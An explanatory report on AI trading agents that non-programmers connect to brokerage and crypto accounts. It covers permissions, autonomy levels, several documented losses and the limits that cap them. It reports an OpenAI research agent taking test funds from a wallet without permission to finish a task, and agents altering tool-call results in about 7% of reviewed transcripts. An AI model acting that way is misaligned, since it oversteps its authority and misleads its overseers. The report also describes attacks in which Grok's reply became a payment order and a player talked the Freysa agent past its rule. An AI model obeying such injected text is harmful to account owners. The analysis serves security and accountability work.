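# AI agents that non-programmers set up to trade and hold money: permissions, failures and responsibility for losses

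## How a non-programmer puts an agent in charge of money

An AI trading agent is software in which a language model chooses financial actions and carries them out through tools, such as placing an order or sending a payment. An agent can buy a share itself, whereas a chatbot that recommends one leaves the purchase to the user. Since 2025, people who cannot program have been able to set up such an agent through no-code configuration, which uses plain-language instructions, menus or sliders instead of a program ("low-code" products also require a few lines of code). The money may be held with a stockbroker, at a crypto exchange, or in a wallet, which is software that holds the keys to crypto assets and signs transfers. Robinhood, a large US retail broker, is a convenient example because its help pages describe most of the steps.

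### From a sentence to a settled trade

A Robinhood customer might type "buy $50 of this share whenever it falls 3%". Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* suggests a similar order, for $100 of a sample share every time its price drops by 2% or more in one day. The customer's sentence is the core of the mandate, meaning the instructions the user has given the agent about the money, in words and settings.

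An instruction to buy $50 of a share whenever it falls 3% is ambiguous. The user has not said whether the fall is measured from yesterday's closing price, today's high or the price of the last purchase. The more serious ambiguity is how often the agent should buy. Suppose the share stays 3% down for a full trading session of six and a half hours, and the agent checks the price every five minutes. If "whenever" means once a day, the agent spends $50. If it means at every check, the agent places 78 orders and spends $3,900, provided the account holds that much. A programmer has to settle such points before a program will run, but a language model can choose an interpretation and may not tell the user which one.

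The model usually comes from another company. A pre-release agreement from Robinhood describes the agent in its app as a third-party language model with tools, skills and memory. A skill, or plugin, is an add-on that gives an agent a new ability. The model produces output only when another program calls it, so a standing order also needs a timer. Robinhood calls this feature Loops, but its product page for in-app agents, *Put institutional power to work*, still listed Loops as coming soon at the end of October 2026. Until Robinhood releases it, the "whenever" in our sentence apparently has to rely on scheduling in an agent from outside Robinhood.

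The model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that each name one function and its inputs. Ordinary software then executes them. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the functions available to the agent. Suppose the share closed yesterday at $40, so a 3% fall would bring it to $38.80. The agent requests a quote and receives the current price, $38.70, and the previous close. Fifty dollars buys about 1.29 shares at that price, so the agent checks whether the share trades in fractions. It can then simulate the order, which returns any warnings, and place it. Afterwards it can check the order's status, or cancel it if it hasn't been filled.

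These requests travel over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and accounts. Each request needs a credential. At Robinhood, the user logs in once to authorise the connection, and the agent's software presents proof of that login from then on. Crypto exchanges commonly issue an API key instead, a credential that lets outside software use an account, with rights chosen when the key is made. The credential and the account behind it determine the agent's permission scope, meaning the actions, assets, amounts, recipients and times open to it. Robinhood accepts an agent's orders only in a sub-account, a separate account that holds only the money the user makes available to the agent. An outside agent can still read balances and order history in all the user's accounts.

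That restriction is a hard limit, a rule that software outside the model enforces and that the model cannot override. If the user had instead typed "never spend more than $200 a week" into the chat, that would have been a prompt instruction, which the model may misinterpret, lose track of or abandon in response to later messages. An outsider can cause this through prompt injection, in which the agent receives the outsider's text as data, such as a sentence planted in a news article, but follows it as an instruction. The user may also keep a veto through approval prompts, requests to confirm an action before the agent carries it out.

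The agent's part ends once it places the order. Robinhood sends customers' orders to trading firms and exchanges, which pay Robinhood for them, according to the technology news site The Information. One of these firms or exchanges fills the order, usually within about a second. Settlement, the exchange of shares for cash, follows on the next business day under US rules, and an affiliate, Robinhood Securities, handles the clearing. The customer gets a notification on their phone. If a trade looks wrong, the support team can review what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did, as Robinhood (2026) promised in its launch announcement of 27 May 2026. The model's reasoning is harder to see when the agent comes from outside the platform. Jeff Li, a vice-president at the crypto exchange Binance, has said that Binance cannot see it, according to *Binance Creates Operating System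 for Agents as AI Trading Moves Beyond APIs* (Chepkova, 2026).

### Who holds the keys

The user in this example never handles a private key, the secret number that authorises transfers from a crypto wallet. A brokerage account is custodial, meaning the firm keeps the assets and moves them when someone with the right login tells it to. Crypto in an exchange account works in much the same way. The exchange holds the private keys, and the customer has a claim on the exchange. In a self-held wallet, the user's own software stores the private key, and whoever has that key controls the funds. Some companies offer both. Robinhood lists a US company for custodial crypto accounts and a separate Cayman Islands company for its self-custody wallet in the small print of its May announcement.

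An agent that holds a private key can move money without anyone's consent, whereas an agent in a custodial account must send its requests through a firm, using a credential that the user can cancel. The agent with the key signs a transfer and broadcasts it to the computers that run the blockchain. They check that the signature fits the key and that the balance covers the amount, but they cannot check whether the owner intended the transfer. They then add it to a block, a batch of entries mathematically tied to the batch before. Later blocks build on that one, so undoing a confirmed transfer would require most of the network to abandon its shared record and construct another. No help desk can do this, and the money normally comes back only if the recipient returns it. Issuers of some stablecoins (tokens that track a currency such as the dollar) can freeze tokens held at a given address, and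 in 2016 most of the Ethereum network agreed to reverse the outcome of one very large theft, but an ordinary user cannot count on either remedy.

Share trades are also hard to undo, since a broker will not cancel a purchase because the customer regrets it. But a customer whose agent bought the wrong share can still sell it, perhaps at a loss, while a customer whose agent sent coins to the wrong address no longer has those coins to sell.

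### Fixed-rule bots, self-installed agents and agents inside the app

Retail customers had trading software long before language models. A fixed-rule bot buys when a price crosses one threshold and sells when it crosses another, and many such bots let the user set the thresholds from menus. A current example is SoFi's Composer, which the comparison site Finder recommends to cautious investors because it runs predefined strategies that those investors have already reviewed. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a systematisation of research on the security of financial agents, calls such bots programmatic traders and distinguishes them from agents, whose model interprets the market and adapts its strategy as it goes. A fixed rule is crude, but it produces the same order whenever prices are the same, so a user who reads the rule knows what the bot will do.

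Self-installed agents gave that up in return for flexibility. The best known is OpenClaw, open-source software that appeared in late 2025 under the name Clawdbot. The user installs it, links it to a language model and adds abilities through plugins, which can include a crypto wallet. Mao and colleagues classify it as an "agent-as-wallet-holder" design, in which the model controls the private keys directly or has delegated authority to sign. Installation takes patience but almost no programming, since the user gives instructions in ordinary language. But no one else takes responsibility for the arrangement, so the user has to administer a machine that holds money, and OpenClaw's security flaws have made that demanding.

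Owners of such agents who wanted to trade shares also had to connect them to a broker. Before Robinhood opened its platform to agents in May 2026, developers had to scrape a broker's app or use unofficial interfaces, according to SiliconANGLE's *Robinhood opens its platform to AI agents* (2026). Robinhood introduced a sanctioned connection for outside agents, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but setup was still demanding for a beginner. Claude Code users type a command into a terminal, while ChatGPT users turn on "Developer Mode", create an app and paste in a link. Users can open the account only on a desktop computer. A Fortune article (2026), mainly about the credit card for agents that Robinhood launched on the same day, predicted a "technical learning curve" for many consumers. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a Robinhood vice-president, said that the company was aiming at early adopters who would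 bring their own tools.

The agent inside the app removes those steps. According to Robinhood's (2026) announcement of 29 September, the user only has to name the agent, open a dedicated account and choose a model. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the choice was between two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, and the agent then took orders such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". Users pay the standard rate for the model's work, except for one cheaper model that is free until the end of 2026. Robinhood's executives expect the cost to be negligible for most transactions. That is probably right for a single order, but an agent that runs every five minutes to consider spending $50 could run up a bill that is large relative to its trades.

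### Launches and account numbers

According to SiliconANGLE, Robinhood was the first major US retail brokerage to open accounts to outside agents. Roberts also calls it the first firm to release a non-technical trading agent to a giant customer base. He wrote on 29 September that all of the roughly 29 million customers would have access to this agent from that week, but Robinhood's own announcement that day promised the agents "soon", to eligible US customers. On the results call of 27 October, chief executive Vlad Tenev described trading inside the app as something customers could already do, though still at an early stage, according to the Chinese version of the call in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

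Most other firms still rely on connections to outside agents. The crypto exchange Gemini links models such as ChatGPT and Claude to customers' trading accounts, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Gemini Launches AI-Driven Agentic Trading on Crypto Exchange*. Binance followed in August 2026 with Agent OS, a platform on which developers build agents and users grant them access to a funded sub-account. Roberts reports that Coinbase and eToro accept outside agents through MCP, and Finder reports the same of the broker Webull. Roberts also lists the broker Public among the firms that accept outside agents, but Finder says Public keeps the AI inside its own app. Finance Magnates Intelligence counted at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors that connected agents to live client accounts between January and June 2026, according to Chepkova.

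Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, The Information reported, and over 150,000 customers had one by 29 September. Newer figures, which Finder attributes to Robinhood, are about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion in trading volume. On the October call, Tenev said these accounts held over $250 million. He pointed out that each account starts empty, so customers must choose to move money in.

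All these figures come from a company with a product to promote, but even at face value the sums are small. Dividing $250 million by 200,000 customers gives an average of about $1,250 each, and the total is less than a tenth of one per cent of the nearly $400 billion on Robinhood's platform. Many of the accounts probably hold little or nothing. Fatehpuria told The Information in the summer that some customers seemed to use their agents mainly for research, and that others were racing agents against each other or against themselves. Still, the $1.6 billion moved within about five months is more than six times the October balance.

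Robinhood says agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. This widely repeated number counts tool calls, not trades. Roberts describes the agents as "transacting" that often, but a call may only look up a price. Across 150,000 customers, the number averages about 200 calls a day each, which is what one would expect of software that keeps checking and seldom buys.

### The supporters' case

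Tenev presents agents as the next step in Robinhood's mission to "democratize finance for all", and in September he promised active traders "tools once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms". In the company's examples, a long-term investor can have an agent check whether a portfolio is too exposed to one industry and rebalance it. An active trader can test a mean-reversion strategy on past prices and then use it. Such a strategy is a bet that a share that has fallen unusually far will return towards its average. Customers can add data feeds, at $5 to $30 a month each, that cover unusual options activity, trading by members of Congress or, at a later date, satellite images.

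This argument is a good one where programming was the obstacle. Someone who wants 20% of an account in one share and 80% in another, rebalanced every month, has a clear plan, and it is hard to see why carrying it out should require Python. The comparison with hedge funds is less convincing, because a fund also employs people to test a strategy before it trades and others to stop it when it goes wrong. A $10 subscription includes neither. According to The Information, payments for customers' trading activity made up most of Robinhood's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, so agents can be good business for the broker just by trading more, whether or not its customers make money.

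### Four levels of autonomy

How much a customer hands over varies a great deal, even within one product. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy in financial operations:

- **Level 0, advisory.** The agent analyses data and makes recommendations. People take every action.
- **Level 1, supervised.** The agent proposes transactions and executes types that people have approved in advance, within strict limits. People decide on exceptions.
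- **Level 2, delegated.** Within the limits of a policy, the agent carries out many kinds of transaction on its own, and people check its work from time to time.
- **Level 3, fully autonomous.** The agent manages a portfolio or a financial operation with no human oversight of single transactions. People set only high-level goals and constraints.

Under their definition, an agent that needs a person's confirmation for every trade is a co-pilot rather than an autonomous financial agent. Robinhood's in-app agents start out as co-pilots because approvals are on by default. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reports that customers can turn approvals off. The agent's level of autonomy then depends on its mandate. With our order for $50 of one share, it is close to Level 1, since the user has approved one type of transaction in advance. With "find opportunities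 overnight", it is at Level 2 or 3. A customer can therefore turn a co-pilot into a nearly autonomous agent by switching off approvals and giving it one vague instruction, and the app looks the same afterwards.

Finder reports that Robinhood was still rolling out trade approvals for outside agents and that some customers did not have the feature yet. Those customers can tell the agent in a prompt to ask before trading, but the agent may not follow that instruction.

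### What changes when there is no programmer

When a programmer builds a trading system, one person or team writes the specification, tests the system, chooses its permissions and reads the error messages. These jobs remain when a non-programmer sets up an agent, but the user doesn't take on all of them.

The user writes the first draft of the specification, and the model fills in what is missing, such as the meaning of "whenever". The completed version may not be written down anywhere. It may also change, because a language model can respond differently to the same words on another day, and a user who picks another model from the menu is having the same words interpreted by a different model.

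Testing is the step most likely to be skipped. A programmer would run the trading rule on old prices and consider unusual cases, such as a share split, which can halve the quoted price without anyone losing money. Robinhood's simulation function checks a single order and returns warnings, but it does not check the rule that produced the order. A user can ask the agent to test the strategy on past data, but then the same model designs the test, runs it and reports the results to someone who cannot read the code.

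The platform now decides which permissions a customer can choose from. A developer who creates an API key picks its rights one by one and has some idea what each does, whereas a customer setting up an agent in an app chooses among options the broker designed. Many customers will leave the default settings unchanged, so the defaults will often determine what the agent is allowed to do.

Error messages now go to the model first. If the broker rejects an order for lack of funds, the agent receives the rejection and may retry the order, try a smaller one, or give the user its own account of what went wrong. Robinhood advises customers who use outside agents to fix connection faults by disconnecting and reconnecting, then following the AI provider's debugging instructions. It tells them to contact Robinhood if the agent says the error was on Robinhood's side. Most of these customers can't check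 the log to verify that, as a programmer would, so they have to rely on the agent's explanation.

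## Case reports: how agents lost their owners' funds

The best-documented loss so far happened to an owner with technical expertise. Nik Pash works at OpenAI and previously headed AI at Cline, a start-up that makes a coding agent, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. On 22 February 2026 his agent, Lobstar Wilde, sent a stranger crypto tokens with a paper value of several hundred thousand dollars, when the gift should have been worth about $300.

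### Lobstar Wilde and the missing balance

Pash, who writes as pashpashpash, ran the agent on OpenClaw and describes what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. For some weeks the agent could read and write but had no money and no contact with anyone except him. Then, within a week, he gave it a wallet holding $50,000, an X account, API keys for several services and access to trading protocols. Its instructions were vague. SolanaFloor reports that the goal was to turn the $50,000 into $1 million, but Pash recalls telling the agent to be itself and have fun.

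Strangers soon created a memecoin, a token that people trade as a joke or a bet, and named it after the agent. They directed its trading fees and 5% of all the tokens to the agent's wallet. The agent developed a habit that Pash attributes to its reading of Georges Bataille on squandering surplus wealth. It would pick someone begging in its replies on X, buy a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, send it to that person and post a mocking comment. Pash found this funny and let it continue, so the agent was allowed to give tokens to strangers.

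On the morning of the loss, he noticed that the agent had done nothing for more than six hours. The language model's provider was rejecting every request because one message in the conversation contained a tool name longer than the 200-character limit.

The way OpenClaw stores what an agent has learned helps explain why a long name could cost someone money. Pash describes three layers of memory. The first is the conversation context, which contains the messages and tool results the model receives when it produces a response. OpenClaw also saves this context to a transcript file. The second layer is a set of text files on disk that hold the agent's personality, list of tools and notes. OpenClaw inserts these files into the prompt at the start of every session. The third is a search index over the same files, which lets the agent find a note by its meaning. Anything the agent has learned but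 not written to these files is therefore missing from the index too.

OpenClaw has a safeguard for such unwritten knowledge. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, OpenClaw compacts it by having the model summarise the older messages and keeping the recent ones. Just before compaction, a background step called a "memory flush" prompts the agent to save anything important to its files, which should include balances and recent transactions.

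The flush never ran, because it starts when a conversation approaches the size limit and this conversation had stopped for another reason. Each request to the model included the whole conversation, with the faulty message in it, so the provider refused every request before it reached the model. Pash tried to compact the conversation by hand, but compaction also needs a successful call to the model, so he got the same error. He had to start a new session, which discarded the conversation without a summary or a flush. He was using an older version of OpenClaw and understands that a newer one had already fixed the bug.

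The new session loaded the files, so the agent still had its personality and tools. Pash told it to read the old conversations and catch up. Within minutes he could not distinguish it from the agent that had crashed, and it had resumed its routine with beggars. But it had not recovered the fact that the wallet already held a very large number of Lobstar tokens. Pash says this information existed only in the dead session. That seems slightly inconsistent with his statement that the agent read the old transcripts, which may well have included some record of the balance. Perhaps the agent picked up its old routine from them but missed the balance.

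A stranger asked the agent for 4 SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of Lobstar tokens but checked its balance only afterwards, so it had no earlier figure from which to work out how many it had just bought. It counted all 52 million tokens it held as the purchase and sent them all.

*AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) gives another explanation, a software bug that multiplied the intended number of tokens by 1,000. HODL FM, a crypto news site, quoted an X user who said a misplaced decimal point had made the agent send 52.439 million tokens instead of 52,439. The numbers seem to fit, because the agent's whole holding happened to be worth roughly a thousand times the sum requested. But the transfer also emptied the wallet of Lobstar tokens. That would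 be expected under Pash's explanation, whereas an error of three decimal places would have matched the entire balance only by coincidence.

The size of the loss depends on when the tokens are priced. Oramas (2026), in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, values them at $250,000 at the time of the transfer and more than $420,000 later. Pash's figure is about $450,000. Le (2026), in *Autonomous Bot Built by OpenAI Developer Misfires $50,000 Solana Wallet*, gives $441,780 and reports that the price rose from $0.0038 to $0.011 as the story spread. At those two prices, the tokens would be worth about $199,000 and $577,000.

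The recipient sold all the tokens within about fifteen minutes, for about $40,000 according to HODL FM and Oramas, or about $50,000 according to Le. The lower figure is 16% of the tokens' paper value at the time of transfer. A small memecoin has few buyers at any moment, and each sale lowers the price for the next, so a price set by trades of a few hundred dollars is a poor guide to what 5% of the supply will fetch.

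Strangers had given the agent nearly all of the $450,000 in tokens that it gave away, and Pash had spent about $300 of his own money on them. The publicity increased trading in the token, which paid fees into the wallet, and by the end of the day the wallet held over $300,000. Some X users suspected a stunt. Anyone can confirm the transfer on the blockchain, but the only evidence of why it happened is Pash's word and logs from his own system. His account does at least include details that embarrass him, such as the outdated software.

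He acknowledges that his training helped him read the error, understand why the conversation would not load and find a way around it. He writes that "these bugs have real consequences" for someone who does not know why a reset erases the conversation but leaves the files. At present, he says, users are protected by knowing how much text a model can hold, what survives a reset, and that they should check a balance before and after a transaction. He knew all this and still made the mistake. A lay user would have seen a message about a string with too many characters, and many would have started a new session, as he did. The restarted agent would have seemed normal to them, as it did to him, so they would have had no reason to ask what was missing.

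### The Grok-linked wallet and the reply that became an order

The Lobstar Wilde case did not involve an attacker. Ten weeks later, on 4 May 2026, an attacker took 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. The wallet was on Bankr, a trading platform whose agent accepts orders in ordinary language, including public posts on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, as Grok's had. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said the wallet had no administrator at xAI. It had still become valuable because it received a share of DRB trading fees.

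The attacker first expanded the wallet's permissions by sending it a Bankr Club membership token, a unique crypto token that works like a membership card. Bankr's software gave fuller transfer powers to any wallet that held this token, and the owner of a crypto wallet cannot normally refuse an incoming token.

He then posted an encoded message. Grok translated it in a public reply, and the translation was a payment order addressed to Bankr's bot. The bot, which was monitoring X for orders, treated the reply as an order and sent the tokens to the attacker's address. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* notes that the attacker never obtained a private key. The original message has since disappeared from X, so published descriptions of it are second-hand.

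Bankr explained that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet". This rule works for a person who decides what to post, but Grok's account replies to strangers, so the rule gives the account holder's authority to anyone who can get Grok to post a particular sentence. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, a review by Ultra Lab, which makes a tool that scans prompts for weaknesses, calls this a confused-deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. The review places the fault in Bankr's authorisation rules, not in Grok's instructions. This seems right, since Grok was only translating a text on request, and refusing to translate would have made it less useful without making Bankr's rule any safer.

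0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok, but that the developers did not carry this block over when they rewrote the agent. Ultra Lab says instead that the block was in place and the membership token bypassed it. 0xDeployer's account is more credible because he had access to the code and the account reflects badly on his own company. Ultra Lab also cites one outlet's report that someone had already taken about $330,000 from the same wallet in March 2025, shortly before Bankr introduced the block. Ultra Lab found no statement from Bankr confirming that theft, but if the report is accurate, the rewrite reintroduced a vulnerability that had already been exploited.

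CryptoSlate gives estimates of the May theft ranging from $155,000 to $200,000, and BeInCrypto values the tokens at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer. The thief quickly moved them to a second wallet and sold them. According to 0xDeployer, 80% of the funds came back, and he left the remaining 20%, about $35,000 at BeInCrypto's valuation, for discussion with DRB holders. Some reports described the retained part as an informal bug bounty, like the rewards companies pay people who report security flaws. A group called the DRB Task Force objected that this was plain theft, and that the attacker had offered to return 80% only after community members had identified him. Ultra Lab mentions that another outlet reported a full return, and saw no confirmation of either figure on the blockchain.

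After the theft, Bankr restored its block on Grok and made it stricter. It also directed wallet owners to optional settings, including one that stops the bot from acting on replies on X. A cap on each transfer or a list of approved recipients could have reduced or prevented the loss, but these also help only people who know they exist.

An attacker also gained access to 14 wallets on Bankr that month, as the company confirmed in BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*. Bankr halted transactions while it investigated and promised to reimburse the affected users in full. The report does not establish whether the attacker deceived an agent or stole a credential, so it is too early to count this as a second case of one bot obeying another. It may still be more worrying for customers than the Grok incident, because Grok's wallet was unusual in having no human in charge.

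### Stolen access: aixbt and 3Commas

An attacker who gains access to the owner's controls can take funds without tricking the agent. On 18 March 2025, aixbt, an AI agent that posts commentary on crypto markets, lost 55.5 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), then worth about $106,200, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*. The attacker reportedly got into the dashboard that the agent's operators used to give it instructions and queued two prompts that ordered a transfer.

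The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) mentions malicious prompting but also quotes the account's maintainer, who said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". Both statements can be true, because the attacker sent the prompts through the operators' own channel and the agent had no evident way to tell them from genuine orders. With a prompt injection, by contrast, a better model might at least detect that the order came from an outsider. The maintainers responded as one would to a break-in, by pausing the dashboard and moving their keys.

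The largest loss of this kind predates today's agents. 3Commas lets retail customers connect trading bots to their accounts at crypto exchanges. In breaches during 2022 and 2023, outsiders obtained around 100,000 of its users' API keys, which contributed to losses of more than $20 million, according to Bitfinex's *AI Trading Agents*. Many of the keys had broader permissions than the bots needed. Bitfinex, an exchange, recommends its own key settings in the same article, so it has an interest in telling users to limit key permissions. The article does not break down the losses by type of key.

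A thief can profit from a stolen key even if it has no withdrawal rights, by making the victim's account buy something at an inflated price from an account the thief controls. Like users of agents now, 3Commas customers gave a third party standing access to an account, mostly without the expertise to judge how much access was necessary. Using a language model creates more ways to misuse that access, in addition to the existing ones.

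### Five causes, unevenly documented

The cases fall under five causes, though the record for two of them is almost empty.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Best-documented case | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost state | The agent lacks a fact about the account that it once had | Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | $250,000 to $450,000 on paper; $40,000 to $50,000 when sold |
| Misread intent | The agent interprets the mandate in a way the owner did not mean | No well-documented trading loss | – |
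| Outsider's instruction | The agent acts on text from someone with no authority over the money | Grok-linked Bankr wallet, May 2026 | $155,000 to $200,000, of which 80% came back according to Bankr |
| Stolen credential | An outsider uses the owner's own access | aixbt, March 2025; 3Commas, 2022–23 | About $106,000; more than $20 million |
| Malicious add-on | A package the owner installed works against the owner | No well-documented trading loss | – |

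According to Pash, Lobstar Wilde interpreted the stranger's request correctly and chose a gift of about the right size, but was wrong about how many tokens it had just bought. Clearer instructions about charity would not have given the agent the balance it was missing. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated entry in a monitor of press reports, instead attributes the loss to a misread request for a small donation. Ultra Lab counts the agent's compliance with the stranger's sob story as one of two failures, but Pash had allowed such gifts, and the stranger had asked for only 4 SOL.

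The Lobstar Wilde and Grok-linked wallet losses fall into different categories, but in both cases a protection disappeared during a changeover. Pash's agent lost its record of a balance when he started a new session, and Bankr's agent lost a block when its developers rewrote the code. Both agents kept working, and neither changeover produced a warning. A non-programmer has little chance of noticing such a gap, and Bankr's customers had no part in the rewrite.

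A game called Freysa was also a precursor to the Grok case. In November 2024 its organisers gave an agent a pot of money and one rule, never to transfer it, and charged players for each attempt to talk the agent out of the rule. According to Ultra Lab, 195 players made 482 attempts, and the player who made the last one won 13.19 ether, about $47,000, by persuading the agent that the function for paying money out was for taking it in. This hardly counts as an owner's loss, since the organisers had invited the attack. But the rule was only a prompt instruction, and it failed after holding for 481 attempts.

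Misread intent is probably common, since even a one-line order can be ambiguous, but the closest documented loss involves running costs. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) retells how Branden Jenkins, head of the billing company Maxio, gave an agent a prepaid budget for its use of a language model, set to charge his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. The agent spent $1,000 over a weekend, which did not much trouble Jenkins. He may have thought of that figure as a limit, but the setting made it the size of each refill. The agent followed the setting, so the mismatch was between what Jenkins intended and what he had configured.

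There are warnings about malicious add-ons but few case histories. Bitfinex notes that plugins extend what an attacker can reach, but it names no victim. This scarcity of cases is weak evidence of safety, because an owner whose wallet is emptied after a malicious package copies the private key may not know which software was responsible. Some losses from add-ons may therefore be mistaken for credential theft.

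One recent incident fits none of the five causes. On 26 June 2026, an internal research model at OpenAI was updating a crypto trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. After failing to get free ones, it used a funded wallet without permission, as Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*. The harm was slight because test tokens have almost no value, but it was a new kind of harm, since the agent took money from someone outside the task to finish it. If a retail agent did the same with real money, its owner could face a claim from the victim.

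### What never reaches the record

These cases show how certain failures can happen, but not how often agents lose money. Calculating a rate requires a count of losses and a count of the agents at risk over the same period, and public reports supply neither. Comparing a handful of famous crypto thefts with the number of agentic accounts at Robinhood would be meaningless, because none of those thefts happened there.

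The sample also over-represents public failures. Lobstar Wilde, Grok and aixbt all posted on X and held crypto, so journalists could look up the transfers on a public ledger. A bad purchase in a brokerage account leaves no public trace, and even the owner may blame the market rather than the agent. Such unreported losses probably include most cases of misread intent, which would explain the empty row in the table better than the idea that agents seldom misunderstand people. We know of Jenkins's $1,000 only because he was willing to talk about it.

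Incident databases have the same gaps, and their own criteria exclude further cases. The security firm Halborn lists each month's large thefts from decentralised finance. Its list for May 2026 has twelve, each above $1 million, so the Grok-linked theft would have been too small to include. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* requires a link to a primary source with each submission, a sensible rule that excludes any loss nobody has published. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, kept by METR, which evaluates AI models, had 44 entries when last updated, but it collects cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so it would not include an honest mistake about a balance. Adding these lists together would not produce a total, because each counts something different.

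The record also contains errors, some of which come from the agent itself. Lobstar Wilde posted that it had intended to send the beggar $4, according to ForkLog, but the request was for 4 SOL, about eighty times as much. AgentRisk, a small registry of agent failures, lists the case as a payment of $250,000 instead of $4, an overpayment of 62,500 times. If the intended payment was about $300, Pash's figure, the multiple is closer to 830. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the entry on the Grok-linked wallet, is based on two press reports and qualifies nearly every statement with "reportedly". That caution is proper, but a reader who finds the same theft in several databases may still assume that it has been independently confirmed.

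Better evidence would have to come from logs. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that an agent's own account is not enough to decide a claim. They cite an investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where investigators found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. They also note that the provider often holds the logs, so a user may have to get the evidence from the party they are complaining about.

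A brokerage is better placed than any outside database to count how often agents misread their owners' requests, because a support team such as Robinhood's can compare a customer's request with the agent's actions. It could provide a first estimate by publishing the number of reviews that found a mismatch each year, along with the number of active accounts and the sums involved.

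## Analysis of permission limits: what each one stops

An owner can work out beforehand how much a set of permissions would let an agent lose, though nobody can yet say how often agents lose money. The possible loss depends largely on who enforces each limit and whether it is a hard limit or only an instruction in the prompt.

### API keys without withdrawal rights

The simplest hard limit is a key that can trade but cannot withdraw. The exchange enforces this by checking the key's rights each time a request arrives. Neither a thief who copies the key nor an agent that makes a mistake can use it to send the balance to another wallet.

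The crypto exchange Kraken makes it easy to limit an agent's permissions. According to Kraken's documentation, when a user of its command-line program signs in through a browser, the program saves a key that has no withdrawal rights and expires within 90 days. A person has to sign in, because neither a script nor an agent can create a key. Users can also make a key by hand and give it broader rights than the agent needs, a mistake many 3Commas customers made.

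Kraken adds a second restriction for agents. The user starts an MCP server with a list of allowed services, which by default includes practice trading but not live orders. Adding "trade" to the list allows live orders, and adding "funding" allows withdrawals if the key also permits them. The list is a weaker limit than the key because the server runs on the user's computer. An agent that can run commands there could in principle restart the server with a longer list, but it could not add rights to the key, which Kraken checks on its own machines.

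Binance does not let agents withdraw funds. The guide to its MCP connection describes withdrawals as "never available". The technology site tbreak reports that withdrawals are off by default and that users can turn them on, but Binance's own guide is the better authority.

### Funded sub-accounts

A sub-account is meant to limit the loss to the money inside it, and the broker or exchange enforces its boundary. At Binance the sub-account starts empty and the agent cannot pull money in from the main account, so the customer has to make each deposit on the website. Bybit, another large crypto exchange, puts every customer who connects an agent into an "AI Sub-Account" by default. Bybit (2026) says in its launch announcement that nobody can log in to this account directly and that the agent cannot move money from it to another account.

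The account balance caps losses only if the account cannot borrow. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a pre-release contract for employees who tested the in-app agent, warns that a customer who opens the agent's account with margin (money borrowed from the broker) can lose more than the original investment. The terms for the public may differ, but the warning applies to margin accounts generally. Binance lets customers give agents access to margin and futures trading. With ten times leverage, $1,000 controls a $10,000 position, and a 10% fall in its value loses the full $1,000. Bybit lets customers cap the leverage on each AI sub-account, which is a sensible limit to use alongside the sub-account itself.

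Top-ups also raise the maximum loss. A customer who puts in $500 and refills the account four times has risked $2,500, though the account never held more than $500 at once. A crypto wallet has a weakness that a brokerage sub-account lacks, because anyone who knows its address can pay into it, and the agent may end up controlling far more than the $300 its owner put in.

### Caps and the three-day theft

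A daily transfer cap limits how fast money can leave the account. If the cap is $500 and a thief takes control of the agent, an owner who notices after three days has lost at most $1,500, even if the account held $20,000. Without the cap, the thief could have taken everything in one transfer. A cap on each transaction does much less by itself, because the thief can still empty the account with 40 payments of $500.

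If the daily allowance resets at midnight, a thief who starts at five to midnight can use four allowances within 72 hours and take $2,000. The *Outflow policy* of MetaMask, which makes crypto wallets, closes this gap by counting everything that has left over the previous 24 hours. *Custom policies* from Circle, the issuer of the stablecoin USDC, requires an owner who sets a global limit to choose caps per transaction, day, week and month, none of them larger than the next. A weekly cap of $800 would reduce the $1,500 theft to $800 if all three days fell in the same week.

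A cap also works only if the agent cannot change it. According to Binance's *Security settings*, the agent in Binance's crypto wallet can read the limits, but only the user can change them, in the app. Circle confirms a change by emailing a one-time code, which is a reasonable check unless the owner has also given the agent access to the inbox, where it can read the code.

Binance's wallet has daily limits of $50,000 for swapping one token for another and $100,000 for decentralised finance (financial services that run as programs on a blockchain), according to tbreak. Binance's settings page gives $5,000 as an example of a daily limit and doesn't state a default. If tbreak's figures are right, the limits protect very few retail customers, because most would run out of money long before reaching them. An owner who wants a lower limit, such as $500, has to set it.

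### Lists of allowed recipients and assets

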